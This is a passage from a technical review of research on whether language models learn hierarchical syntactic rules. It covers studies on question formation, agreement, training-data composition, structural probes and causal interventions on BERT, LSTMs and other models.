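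The question examples could not include center-embedded sentences, because those would reveal which auxiliary moves. Qin and colleagues therefore varied only the copying examples. One training set had no copying examples, one had only right-branching statements, and one had only center-embedded statements. They trained 50 networks on each set, from different random starting points. All the networks answered new ambiguous questions perfectly. On disambiguating questions, the networks that had copied only center-embedded statements strongly favored the structural rule. No network trained without center-embedded statements learned that rule.

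The networks that failed had not necessarily learned the linear rule. With only right-branching statements to copy, accuracy was about 25%, the score expected from choosing at random among "do", "does", "don't" and "doesn't". When center-embedded statements made up 1% of the copying examples, accuracy fell to 0%, meaning the networks now consistently moved the first auxiliary. They apparently needed some experience with center-embedded sentences to apply any rule to them, and much more to apply the structural rule.

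These results bear on Chomsky's argument about children. A child may never hear "Is the dog that is in the corner hungry?", but may well hear "The dog that is in the corner is hungry". Some networks trained only on simple questions and complex statements still formed complex questions correctly. Qin and colleagues point out that the linguist David Lightfoot similarly proposed in 1989 that children can learn a rule from simple examples if the rest of their input is rich.

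For the tense task, the main examples could include center-embedded sentences as long as the nouns matched in number. Qin and colleagues varied the share of these sentences, such as "The keys that unlock the cabinets are here", from 5% to 95%. The rest were like "The keys to the cabinets are here", which they count as right-branching because "to the cabinets" is not a clause. With 5% center embedding, most networks scored below 50% on disambiguating sentences with a prepositional phrase and about 50% on those with a relative clause. As the share rose to 50%, most networks succeeded on both kinds, so training on relative clauses also improved agreement across prepositional phrases. However, the test sentences came from McCoy and colleagues' tense data, so the networks could have switched to the first-noun rule rather than a structural one.

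### Competition between the rules

All 50 networks trained on McCoy and colleagues' original question data scored 0% on disambiguating questions when their training error stopped falling. With further training, some rose to 100% and stayed there, while others swung up and down until training ended. These changes did not appear in the networks' accuracy on ambiguous questions.

Qin and colleagues measured these swings by testing each network every 2,000 steps and averaging the size of the changes. If Accₜ is the accuracy at checkpoint t and |T| is the number of checkpoints, the *total variation* is

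TV = (1/|T|) × Σ |Accₜ − Accₜ₋₁|.

Suppose one network scores 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% at successive checkpoints, and another scores 0%, 90%, 10%, 95% and 100%. Both go from 0% to 100%, but the average change between checkpoints, up or down, is 25 percentage points for the first and 65 for the second.

Qin and colleagues then trained 50 networks on each of five mixtures of right-branching and center-embedded copying examples. In every mixture, the runs with low total variation ended near either 0% or 100%. The mixture affected how many runs followed each rule and how many never settled. When 10% of the statements were right-branching, for example, some stable runs ended with the structural rule and others with the linear one. No network settled at an intermediate value such as 60%, which was possible in principle, perhaps by applying one rule to some auxiliaries and the other rule to the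 rest. They conclude that the two rules compete during training and that a run becomes stable only when one becomes dominant.

Ahuja and colleagues found more direct evidence of competition by switching off attention heads. They took a network partway through training, when it scored 30% on disambiguating questions, and searched for heads to remove. Removing one set left a subnetwork that scored 100% on these questions. Removing a different set left one that scored 0% on them but still 100% on ambiguous questions, as the linear rule would. The same search found neither kind of subnetwork in networks with random parameters, so the search had not created them.

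Both subnetworks remained for most of training, even as the full network's answers became more structural. But when Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 disambiguating questions to the 100,000 training examples, they found no linear subnetwork with any of the 128 search settings they tried. A model trained on ambiguous data can therefore contain a linear mechanism that isn't apparent from its answers, but clear evidence against the linear rule seems to keep that mechanism from forming. The results were similar with 4 and 16 heads per layer. With one head per layer, the search usually found neither subnetwork, even though the full network generalized fairly well.

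### Variety of sentence structures

The number of different structures in the training data also matters. "My unicorn loves her rabbit" and "Your zebra eats some apples" have different words but the same syntax tree. Qin and colleagues kept the number of copied center-embedded statements at 50,000 and varied how many tree shapes they covered:

| Tree shapes | Training | What the networks learned |
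|---|---|---|
| fewer than 5 | stable | answers for familiar shapes, with no general rule |
| 5 to 20 | unstable | different results in different runs |
| at least 50 | stable | the structural rule |

The first row is an exception to the pattern of stable runs ending near 0% or 100%. Networks that had copied statements of only one shape applied the structural rule to test sentences with that shape or a similar one. On the least similar sentences, their accuracy dropped to about 25%, the level of random guessing. When networks had copied statements of five shapes, accuracy no longer depended on similarity.

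Qin and colleagues also varied the shapes of just 1% of the copied statements while the other 99% were right-branching. The same three stages appeared, except that the most varied data led to the linear rule. In these experiments, variety determined whether a network adopted a general rule at all, and the share of center-embedded sentences determined which rule it adopted. The networks had a vocabulary of only 72 items, so the thresholds of 5 and 50 shapes should not be expected to hold for natural text.

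### Is the structural rule simpler?

Ahuja and colleagues proposed that a structural grammar can be the simpler description of whole sentences, even though "agree with the nearest noun" looks simpler than "agree with the head of the subject". To test this, they adapted a method that Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier used in a 2011 paper to argue that an ideal learner could infer from speech to children that language has phrase structure, without knowing this in advance.

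The method compares *grammars*, sets of rules that generate sentences, using three quantities:

- The *prior*, p(G), is the probability of grammar G before the learner sees any data. It is higher for simpler grammars.
- The *likelihood*, p(D | G), is the probability that the grammar would generate the data D. It is low if the grammar also allows many sentences that never occur.
- The *posterior*, p(G | D), is the probability of the grammar given the data. It is proportional to p(D | G) × p(G), so a grammar does best if it is both simple and a good fit.

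A grammar's prior probability is the product of the probabilities of all the choices needed to write it down, including how many category symbols it has, how many rules each symbol has and what each rule contains. In the main analysis, each additional category symbol halves the probability of the symbol count, and each additional rule for a symbol halves the probability of that symbol's rule count.

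A *phrase-structure grammar* can define a phrase once and use it in several places. This one generates sentences such as "the dog near the cat sees the bird":

```
sentence     → noun-phrase verb noun-phrase
noun-phrase  → the noun
noun-phrase  → the noun near the noun
```

A *regular grammar* produces one word at a time, and after each word it keeps only a symbol for what can come next. To generate exactly the same sentences, it needs something like this:

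```
start → the A      E → verb F
A → noun B         F → the G
B → near C         G → noun
B → verb F         G → noun H
C → the D          H → near I
D → noun E         I → the J
                   J → noun
```

The phrase-structure grammar uses 13 symbols, counting both sides of every rule, and the regular grammar uses 37. The regular grammar has to describe a noun phrase twice, because a verb must follow the first one and the sentence may end after the second. Adding relative clauses to the phrase-structure grammar would take one more rule, "noun-phrase → the noun that verb noun-phrase". The regular grammar would need new rules in both places, and if clauses could also interrupt one another, it could only allow nesting to a fixed depth.

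Ahuja and colleagues wrote a phrase-structure grammar that followed the structural rule for agreement and a regular grammar that followed the nearest-noun rule. They compared these with a list of memorized sentence patterns and a *one-state grammar*, a very simple regular grammar in which any kind of word can follow any other. Every pattern in the data, such as "determiner, singular noun, verb", fit both agreement rules. One dataset had 120 patterns, some with relative clauses, and the other had 12, all without them. The table gives log probabilities, so values closer to zero are better, and the posterior column is the sum of the other two.

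| Data | Grammar | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 patterns | Phrase-structure | −367 | −639 | **−1006** |
| | Regular, nearest noun | −619 | −616 | −1235 |
| | Memorized list | −4567 | −574 | −5141 |
| | One-state | −58 | −2297 | −2355 |
| 12 patterns | Phrase-structure | −169 | −34 | −203 |
| | Regular, nearest noun | −190 | −30 | −220 |
| | Memorized list | −281 | −30 | −311 |
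| | One-state | −51 | −121 | **−172** |

With 120 patterns, the regular grammar fits the data slightly better than the phrase-structure grammar, but it needs 63 rules instead of 38, so the phrase-structure grammar has the higher posterior probability. This held under all 49 combinations of prior settings tested. With 12 patterns, the one-state grammar has the highest posterior because there is too little data to justify anything more complicated, but the phrase-structure grammar still beats the nearest-noun grammar.

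The behavior of transformers trained on sentences from the two datasets roughly matched the posteriors. Transformers trained on 120 patterns chose the structurally correct main verb nearly 100% of the time, while those trained on 12 patterns chose it about 50% of the time, showing no preference for either rule.

Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that this match is only a correlation across two datasets. Other explanations are possible, since the larger dataset has both center embedding and more variety, the two properties that Qin and colleagues found to matter. The comparison also changes the agreement rule along with the type of grammar, because the phrase-structure grammar follows the structural rule and the regular grammar follows the nearest-noun rule. Scoring a phrase-structure grammar with nearest-noun agreement, or a regular grammar with structural agreement up to a limited depth,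 would help show how much the agreement rule itself contributes.

The networks also behaved differently from an ideal learner, whose posterior does not depend on the number of layers. On the 12-pattern data, two-layer transformers scored about 0%, as the nearest-noun rule predicts, while deeper ones showed no preference for either rule. Qin and colleagues add that simplicity cannot explain why networks learn the linear rule first, or why networks trained on the same data end up with different rules.

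### What pretraining on natural text adds

In *Coloring the Blank Slate*, Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022) tested whether *pretraining* on large collections of ordinary text changes how a model generalizes from ambiguous examples. They further trained two English models, T5 and BART, and their multilingual versions, mT5 and mBART, on 100,000 examples of forming questions or passives. The table shows how often each model moved the auxiliary or noun that the structural rule predicts.

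| Network | English questions | German questions | English passives | German passives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, no pretraining | 11% | 33% | 5% | 44% |
| Transformer, no pretraining | 7% | 5% | 4% | 7% |
| T5 | 87% | not tested | 100% | not tested |
| mT5 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| BART | 96% | not tested | 100% | not tested |
| mBART | 59% | 82% | 80% | 98% |

When the networks without pretraining were wrong, they had nearly always followed the linear rule. The pretrained models differed because of what they had learned during pretraining, not because they were much larger. We can rule out size because versions of the pretrained models with randomized parameters also relied mainly on linear rules.

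T5 may have learned a general preference for structural rules or specific knowledge of English and German. Ordinary text contains questions whose subjects include relative clauses, so T5 may already have learned how to form them. Mueller and colleagues used improbable sentences about yaks and unicorns to prevent the models from relying on familiar word combinations, but this does not remove any knowledge the models already had of the construction.

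Experiments by Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that structural knowledge does not transfer easily. Besides the English-only models described earlier, they trained models first on German, Russian or Japanese and then on English text without attractors or deep nesting. Including sentences with these features in the first language improved English agreement by only 1.7, 1.0 and 0.5 percentage points, compared with 5.5 when the first language was also English. They then repeated the English-only experiment but gave every word a new token in the second stage, as if it were a foreign language with identical grammar. The gain fell to 0.8 points, but keeping 1,000 tokens the same restored it. However, all the models without shared tokens were close to chance, so they may have learned too little about agreement for any transfer to be visible.

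### Representing a feature and preferring it

A model can also have the information that a structural rule needs and still generalize by a different rule. *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tests for this with a set of tasks called MSGS. In one task, a model learns to sort sentences into two groups. In the training data, every sentence in the first group has a main verb ending in "-ing" and contains the word "the", while sentences in the second group have neither. Each test sentence has only one of the two properties, so the group the model picks shows which property it used.

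The 20 tasks pair four linguistic features with five surface features, such as sentence length or whether "the" comes before "a". The score is a correlation between the model's answers and the linguistic feature. It is 1 if the model always follows the linguistic feature, −1 if it always follows the surface feature, and 0 if it has no preference. Control tasks with unambiguous training data test whether the model can learn each feature.

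Warstadt and colleagues pretrained twelve versions of RoBERTa, a transformer that learns by filling in missing words, on 1 million to 1 billion words. They also tested the published version, which was trained on about 30 billion words. Models with little pretraining could already use the linguistic features in the control tasks, but they strongly preferred surface features when both worked. Only the published model preferred linguistic features with some regularity. Adding disambiguating examples, at 0.1% to 1% of the training data, could change a model's choice, and models with more pretraining generally needed fewer.

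Only some of these features concern sentence structure, such as which verb is the main verb in "Cats who eat mice are purring." Others, such as whether a sentence contains an adjective or an irregular past tense, do not. The overall result is therefore about linguistic features in general, not specifically about structural rules.

Later work on smaller datasets found a similar gap. The BabyLM challenge, a competition to train models on at most 100 million words, used 11 of the MSGS tasks in 2023. One entry, *Mini Minds* (2023), reports correlations above 0.9 on the control tasks and lower scores on nearly all the ambiguous ones.

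Large models can also learn a task from examples in a prompt (*in-context learning*), which raises the same question of which rule they infer when the examples are ambiguous. Mueller and others studied this in a 2024 paper, *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*. According to Ahuja and colleagues' summary, models varied widely in whether they inferred the structural rule, depending on their training data, and models trained on computer code generalized better. Newer models may behave differently. In a 2026 test, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose the grammatical question at least 96.8% of the time, but it only had to pick the grammatical sentence from a pair, not infer a rule from ambiguous examples.

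### Learning from as much language as a child hears

Models like T5 and RoBERTa learned from far more text than any child encounters, so their success is weak evidence that a child's input would be enough. In *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023), Yedetore, Linzen, Frank and McCoy trained LSTMs and transformers on 9.6 million words from CHILDES, a collection of conversations with children. The networks did not learn the structural rule for questions. Mueller and Linzen reported a more positive result the same year. According to Ahuja and colleagues, they found that pretraining on CHILDES gave transformers a preference for structural rules with far less text than pretraining on Wikipedia required. The two studies used different training methods, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of speech to children.

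Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, compared several constructions under the same conditions. Their benchmark, PoSH-Bench, covers four parts of English that linguists have cited as too rare or ambiguous in children's input to learn without innate knowledge:

- *question formation*, including questions with relative clauses inside the subject;
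- *islands*, the phrases that a question word cannot move out of;
- *binding*, which determines what words like "herself" can refer to;
- *wanna contraction*, which allows "When do you wanna laugh?" but not "Who do you wanna laugh?"

They trained transformers, LSTMs and 5-gram models on 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words. Estimates of what children hear by age five range from 6 to 60 million. About three quarters of the text in the three smaller sets was transcribed speech, and the rest included stories and simplified encyclopedia articles. In one version of these sets, they removed questions with relative clauses inside the subject, along with the sentences most informative about binding. In another, they included both kinds of sentence at their natural rates, and the questions made up about 0.2% of all sentences. A third version used only Wikipedia.

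The question scores were close to the 50% expected from guessing:

| Model and training text | 10M words | 30M | 50M | 100M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, child-oriented, informative sentences removed | 56% | 55% | 54% | not tested |
| Transformer, child-oriented, informative sentences included | 55% | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| Transformer, Wikipedia | 61% | 59% | 59% | 60% |
| 5-gram, child-oriented, informative sentences removed | 61% | 57% | 57% | not tested |

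Neither more text nor the informative questions helped. GPT-2, which has the same design as most of these transformers but learned from far more text, scored 79%. The older children in Crain and Nakayama's study, aged about four and a half to six, formed such questions correctly 80% of the time, although producing a question is a different task from comparing two sentences.

Yang and colleagues emphasize that transformers scored above chance on all four constructions after training on only 10 million words, without direct evidence. They argue that this challenges the claim that such learning requires innate syntax. The question results give that argument weaker support, because the 5-gram model did slightly better on questions than the transformers trained on the same text, which shows that a model can score slightly above chance without using sentence structure.

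The binding scores are higher, reaching 73% with 100 million words of child-oriented text, but models may not need structure to reach them either. In both example pairs that Yang and colleagues give, such as "The boy said the girl likes herself", the correct word matches the nearest noun. They also conclude from a statistical analysis that child-oriented text is more effective than Wikipedia for questions, but the raw scores in the table show the opposite.

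Word counts understate how much text these models process. In their review, Bazin and colleagues point out that most models in this line of research go through their text three to ten times. A model that reads 100 million words ten times processes a billion, while a child hears each sentence once. They also find that replacing ordinary text with text closer to what children hear has mixed effects on models' scores on grammatical tests.

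Yang and colleagues then tested whether built-in preferences could make up for limited data. Using 10 million words, they compared an ordinary transformer with three modified versions:

- *Practice with nesting.* The model first trained on an artificial language of nested dependencies, similar to matching brackets, before seeing any English.
- *Guidance from syntax trees.* Training encouraged attention between words that are close in the sentence's syntax tree, which an automatic parser supplied.
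- *Limited memory.* Attention favored nearby words at first, and this restriction gradually disappeared over ten passes through the text.

Guidance from syntax trees produced the best results on BLiMP and two other broad tests of grammar, followed by limited memory. On PoSH-Bench, the differences were smaller and less consistent. Syntax trees helped with questions and binding but not with islands, where nesting practice combined with limited memory helped most. None of the changes improved all four constructions. The benefit for questions agrees with McCoy and colleagues' finding that correct trees lead networks toward the structural rule, but both networks were given information about sentence structure that a child would have to work out.

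## Whether models represent syntactic structure and use it

A model's answers can match a structural rule even if the model has not computed the sentence's structure. To test whether it has, researchers either try to read the structure from the model's vectors, or change the part of a vector that seems to hold the structure and check whether the model's predictions change accordingly.

### Reading a tree from word vectors

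Researchers usually look for syntactic structure with the *structural probe*, which Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019. They use it to find a *dependency tree*, which links words directly to each other instead of grouping them into phrases. In "Guards often sleep", both "guards" and "often" depend on the verb, so the tree links each to "sleep". The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. It is 1 for "guards" and "sleep" but 2 for "guards" and "often", even though "guards" and "often" are adjacent.

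Let hᵢ be the model's vector for word i at some layer. The probe multiplies the difference between two words' vectors by a matrix B and takes the squared length of the result:

probe distance(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖².

Training adjusts B, but not the language model, to make these distances as close as possible to the tree distances in sentences with known trees. In this invented example, the model's vectors have only three numbers, and B keeps the first two:

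| Word | Model's vector | After multiplying by B |
|---|---|---|
| guards | (1, 0, 5) | (1, 0) |
| often | (0, 1, 2) | (0, 1) |
| sleep | (0, 0, 9) | (0, 0) |

The squared distance from "sleep" is 1 for both "guards" and "often", and the squared distance between "guards" and "often" is 1² + 1² = 2. All three match the distances in the tree. In the original vectors, the third number would outweigh the others and make "guards" and "often" the closest pair. The probe uses squared distances because they add up along a path when each link has its own perpendicular direction.

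To recover a tree, the researchers link the closest pair of words, then the next closest, and so on, skipping any link that would close a loop. The probe's score is the share of the correct links this procedure finds.

### The pull of nearby words

Many syntactically linked words are next to each other, so a probe can score well by favoring links between nearby words. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) measured how much this affects probes. They trained structural probes on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, which fills in missing words using the context on both sides. They also trained an extended probe that reads the direction and type of each link. They tested the probes on annotated web text and on 80,000 sentences built from templates.

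The probes found fewer correct links when the linked words were further apart or deeper in the tree. Adding adverbs, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", separates the subject from the verb without adding another noun. A distance of three words lowered accuracy on the subject-verb link by about 40 percentage points. In sentences with one clause inside another, the probes did better on the inner subject and verb, which are deeper in the tree but closer together. The probes were about as accurate on surprising words as on expected ones, which suggests they were not just picking up familiar word combinations.

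Sentences with a prepositional phrase, such as "Some neighbours by some boys rest", are the most relevant to agreement. The extended probe tended to link "rest" to both "neighbours" and "boys" and produced more wrong trees than right ones. It did worse when the two nouns had the same number, whereas people and models make more agreement errors when the numbers differ. A likely reason is that a verb's form helps identify its subject when only one noun matches it.

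In these trees, a correct link between subject and verb could be a result of agreement instead of its cause. A left-to-right model chooses between "rest" and "rests" one step before it reads the verb and computes the verb's vector.

Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that the errors may arise because the probes learned from too many short links, because the models encode trees in a way that a linear probe cannot recover, or because the models represent the structure poorly. The probes still did far better than a baseline that used only the distance between words, so they were not just linking neighboring words.

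### Probe scores and grammar scores

If models use the trees that probes find, models with more accurate trees might be expected to do better on grammar tests. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested this with 32 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of probe on annotated newspaper text: the structural probe, a variant with a more constrained matrix, and a probe that predicts which word each word depends on. After choosing the best layer for each model, they applied the probes to the grammatical sentences in BLiMP and fitted a line across the models:

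BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe score.

A slope β₁ of 0.133 means that a model whose probe score is 10 points higher should score about 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. The table gives the slopes and, in parentheses, the share of the variation between models that each line explains, adjusted for chance:

| Probe | All of BLiMP | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 (5%) | −0.108 (1%) |
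| Constrained variant | 0.127 (4%) | −0.119 (1%) |
| Predicts the word depended on | 0.000 (0%) | −0.205 (4%) |

None of these slopes differs reliably from zero. Among the separate areas of grammar, only agreement between words like "themselves" and their antecedents showed a reliable relationship, and only with the first two probes. Agarwal and colleagues distrust even this result because a control probe that contained no information about sentence structure predicted models' scores on irregular word forms. They had trained that probe to read similarities between words regardless of context.

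They also looked at individual sentences. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", the link that matters for agreement is between "prints" and "aggravate". They checked whether the structural probe found such links in the sentences where the model preferred the correct verb. They ran this test on four difficult sets, two of them about agreement. On three of the four, the two outcomes matched only 40% to 60% of the time for most models.

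These results are strong evidence against using a probe score to measure a model's grammatical ability, but weaker evidence that models do not use structure. The subject directly precedes the verb in most of BLiMP's agreement sets, so a model can do well on them without representing a syntactic tree. The models' overall BLiMP scores were also close together, which leaves little variation for any probe to predict. Agarwal and colleagues did not alter the representations that the probes found, so they could not test whether the models relied on them.

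### Moving a verb into a relative clause

A more direct test changes the model's representation of structure while leaving the words alone. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, did this with BERT. In "The skater the officers love __ happy", the blank is outside the relative clause "the officers love", so the verb should agree with "skater". They changed BERT's vector at the blank to indicate that the blank was inside the clause:

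1. Collect BERT's vectors for words inside and outside relative clauses. "Book" is inside one in "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" but not in "My cousin liked the book and hated movies", so the identity of the word does not give the answer away. All the verbs are in the past tense, which keeps their form from revealing number.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. This gives a direction along which words inside a clause tend to have positive values and words outside tend to have negative ones. Remove that direction from the vectors, train another classifier on what remains, and repeat until there are eight directions.
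3. Run BERT on the test sentence up to a chosen layer. At the blank, make the vector's values along all eight directions positive to mark it as inside the clause, or negative to mark it as outside.
4. Let the remaining layers compute as usual, and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are".

If cₖ is the original value along direction wₖ, and r is everything in the vector that lies outside the eight directions, the two altered vectors are

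inside = r + 4 × Σ |cₖ|wₖ

outside = r − 4 × Σ |cₖ|wₖ.

For example, a value of −0.5 becomes 2 in the first and −2 in the second. The factor of 4 strengthens the intervention, and other factors gave similar results.

The nouns, their grammatical number and their order all stay the same. A model that agreed with the first or the nearest noun would not use information about clause boundaries, so changing that information should not affect the verb. A model that used the boundary to find the subject should shift toward "are", as if the verb belonged with "officers". Patching between "near" and "that" sentences tests a similar prediction, but those sentences differ by a word.

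In BERT-base, which has 12 layers, marking the blank as inside the clause raised the probability of the wrong verb by up to 14 percentage points, from an average of about 8%. The effect was largest at layer 7. Marking the blank as outside the clause lowered the probability by at most 2 points, which was within the margin of error, but BERT already chose the right verb 95% of the time, so there was little room for improvement. On the sentences BERT originally got wrong, marking the blank as outside lowered the probability of the wrong verb by up to 16 points.

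Several controls make it unlikely that the intervention had merely damaged the model. When both nouns had the same number, or the sentence had no relative clause, the error rate did not change significantly. Changing randomly chosen directions had only small effects that did not follow the predicted pattern. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also had an effect on other types, though a weaker one, so BERT seems to share part of its representation across types.

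Classifiers could tell whether a word was inside or outside a relative clause at every layer, but altering that information affected agreement as predicted only in the middle layers. Ravfogel and colleagues caution that a failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one, because later layers may transform the altered vector in ways a linear method cannot anticipate.

The result shows that BERT uses clause boundaries when it chooses a verb, but not that it finds the head of the subject, because a mixed rule that switched to the nearest noun inside relative clauses would also depend on the boundary. The structural prediction is also clear only when the relative clause has its own subject noun, as in "the officers love". In "The officers that love the skater __ nice", a verb inside the clause would still agree with "officers", so moving the blank inside gives no grammatical reason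 to choose a singular verb. Three of the five types of relative clause in the study lack their own subject noun in this way, and the main results average over all five. An increase in errors on those three types would fit a looser rule that favors any noun on the same side of the boundary as the verb.

### Removing number instead of changing structure

In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) repeatedly trained classifiers to distinguish singular from plural using BERT-base's vectors, and removed the directions the classifiers found, until the classifiers could no longer tell them apart. They then measured agreement on the Wikipedia sentences collected by Linzen and colleagues.

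Removing number from the subject noun lowered accuracy only in the first eight layers. Removing it at the blank mattered only in the last few layers, after the information had reached the blank. BERT also encoded number differently in nouns and verbs, and removing the noun directions at the blank had little effect. One classifier could read number almost perfectly from nouns and verbs together, but removing its directions at the blank hardly affected agreement either, so this is another case in which a probe read information from directions the model did not use.

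Lasri and colleagues blocked attention from the blank to the subject, which lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Blocking attention from every word to the subject lowered it by up to 40 points. Much of the information about the subject must therefore have reached the blank through other words.

These experiments establish that BERT uses the subject's number, but not how it identifies the subject. Few of the Wikipedia sentences contain an attractor, and without one, all three rules can depend on the subject's number. Lasri and colleagues say they are not using the task to assess BERT's syntactic abilities. Their results do complement those of Ravfogel and colleagues, who found that clause boundaries affected the verb mainly in layers 5 to 8. In those layers, information about number was still moving from the subject to the blank, which is when information about structure would help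 select a noun.

### Features behind a garden-path reading

BERT can use the words on both sides of a blank. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2025) studies models that process text from left to right, using *garden-path sentences*, which begin in a way that suggests one structure but turn out to have another. If "After the politician signed the bill" continues with a comma, "the bill" is the object of "signed", but if it continues with "was", "the bill" is the subject of the main clause. "The guitarist knew the song" can similarly continue with either a period or "was".

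They worked mainly with Pythia-70m and used *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that rewrite a model's activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each feature, they estimated how much switching it off would change the difference between the probabilities of the two continuations. They kept the most influential features, 65 for the "signed" sentences and 155 for the "knew" sentences, and labeled each by hand after looking at the text that activated it most strongly.

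Most of these features were in the earliest layers and responded to a single word. One responded to "the", a word that should not favor either structure, but the feature still influenced the model's choice. Hanna and Mueller count such features as spurious. Others had no clear interpretation. Features in later layers were more often syntactic, responding to subjects, objects or the ends of subordinate clauses. As expected, subject features favored "was" and object features favored the comma.

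Labels based on examples can be wrong, so Hanna and Mueller tested theirs by changing the features. In the "signed" sentences, they turned the subject features up at "bill" and switched the object features off. They also moved the end of the subordinate clause by turning up the features for clause endings at the verb and switching them off at "bill". The model's preference then switched from the comma to "was". The opposite kind of change reversed its preference in the "knew" sentences, while changing an equal number of random features had no effect.

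The selected features do not fully account for the model's behavior. A *faithfulness* score of 1 would mean they reproduce the full model's preference by themselves, but the scores were 0.20 for the "knew" sentences and 3.48 for the "signed" sentences. Hanna and Mueller found that a score close to 1 would require many hundreds of features.

The labels are also consistent with rules about word order. One "object" feature responds both to objects and to nouns in prepositional phrases. Hanna and Mueller suggest that it may represent a general grammatical category, since English uses forms like "him" in both positions. But the feature would also fit a rule that skips nouns after verbs and prepositions. Sentences like "The guard said the doctors near the clerk" would help distinguish these interpretations.

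Features for both readings were active in the model at the same time, and a separate probe also assigned some probability to each. But a model can use structural features to predict a word and rely on something else to answer a question about the same sentence. Gemma-2-2b, a larger model, correctly answered 71% to 83% of questions such as "Did the boy feed the chicken?" after "The boy fed the chicken smiled". The features it used to answer barely overlapped with those it used to predict the next word, and changing the syntactic features had little effect on its answers.

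### Attention heads that follow dependency links

Researchers also look for syntax in attention weights. If a head gives its highest weight to the word that the current word depends on, it may be tracking that relation. In *Revealing Redundant Syntax in Large Language Models through Multi-Hop Dependency Paths*, Sashida, Kojima and colleagues (2026) extended this idea to chains of links. In "He sat on the chair", the dependency tree links "sat" to "chair" and "chair" to "on", so two links connect "sat" with "on". They searched for heads that matched single links or such paths in GPT-2 XL, Llama 3 8B, Qwen3-8B and BERT-large.

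Some paths matched attention better than the single links they contained. However, "sat" and "on" are neighbors, so a head that always attended to the previous word would also match the path between them. Sashida and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement without neighboring words. For the path between a noun and the preposition after it, as in "key to the cabinets", the best head in GPT-2 XL originally matched 76% of cases. Excluding neighboring words removed about 85% of those cases and lowered the match to 37%. For the path in "sat on", the match fell only from 71% to 57%, so attention to the previous word cannot explain all of it.

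They then selected the 10% of heads that best matched the link between "sat" and "chair", and the 10% that best matched the path between "sat" and "on". To disable a head, they spread its attention evenly over the earlier words, leaving only the weight on the first token unchanged. The table shows how many percentage points GPT-2 XL lost on BLiMP and on LAMBADA, a test of predicting words from a longer passage:

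| Heads disabled | BLiMP | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|
| Match the single link | 1.35 | 4.70 |
| Match the path | 4.81 | 25.17 |
| Both groups | 7.11 | 32.99 |

These losses were larger than those from disabling random heads, so the selected heads matter to the model. But the much larger losses on LAMBADA suggest that their role is not specific to grammar. Flattening a head's attention removes everything the head does, including any copying from nearby words, so it is a less specific intervention than moving a blank across a clause boundary, where one can predict which wrong verb should become more likely. The experiment also provides little evidence about agreement, because it selected heads for a relation between verbs and prepositional phrases, not between verbs and subjects.

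### How much of the research tests causes

Interventions are still uncommon in this field. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) systematically reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformers that had appeared by July 2025, and found that only 19% used interventions. The review classes 140 articles as mechanistic because they examined a model's internal workings, but some of them only observed those workings without intervening.

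Probes recovered syntactic information in 85% of 147 studies, and 79% of the mechanistic articles reported clear evidence of syntactic knowledge, though Graichen and colleagues note that journals and conferences may favor positive findings. They also found that probes succeeded about equally often across areas of grammar, while models' performance on grammar tests varied considerably between areas. This finding and the results of Agarwal and colleagues both suggest that a probe's success does not reliably show how well a model uses the information the probe finds.

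Studies have examined agreement and sentence structure much more than negation, pronouns or question words. Most of the articles (69%) tested only English, and BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results. Models like BERT, which see the context on both sides of a word, were the only kind tested in 59% of the studies, while 28% tested only left-to-right models and 13% tested both.

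## Units, heads and features that carry grammatical number

The interventions on BERT changed groups of directions in a word's vector. Other researchers have looked for smaller parts, such as single units or attention heads, that carry the subject's number to the verb. The first detailed results came from LSTMs. An LSTM cannot look back at earlier words, so it has to keep the subject's number in its running summary until it reaches the verb. Researchers can track that number from word to word.

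### Where an LSTM loses the subject's number

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) examined the English LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues trained on Wikipedia. They used sentences with five words between the subject and the verb and an attractor three words after the subject. They trained a separate probe at each word from the subject to the verb to read whether the verb should be singular or plural, then tested each probe at all the other positions too. If a probe trained at one word also works at another, the network encodes number in the same way at both.

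The attractor lowered the probes' accuracy only slightly in sentences where the LSTM later preferred the correct verb, but the probes scored below chance after the attractor in sentences where it preferred the wrong one. Because the probes chose between two answers and were usually wrong, they must have been picking up some signal, most likely the attractor's number, although Giulianelli and colleagues describe the number information as lost at that point. In the sentences where the LSTM preferred the wrong verb, the probes also did worse at the subject and the next word, before any attractor. Part of the problem was therefore a poor encoding of the subject, which the nearest-noun rule would not predict.

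In sentences the LSTM got right, a probe trained at the subject worked poorly at later words, while probes trained at the words between the subject and the verb worked at each other's positions. The network seems to encode number in one form when it reads the noun and in a more stable form while it carries the number forward.

Giulianelli and colleagues then tested whether the LSTM uses this information. Just after the network had processed the subject, they shifted its activity slightly so that the probes' predictions moved toward the correct number, then let it continue. Its accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on Gulordava and colleagues' original sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonsense versions. This improvement shows that the LSTM's choice of verb depends on the information the probes detect. The LSTM did not become better at finding subjects, because the researchers supplied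 the correct number. The experiment also does not rule out the first-noun rule, because it did not separate sentences that open with their subject from those in which another noun comes first.

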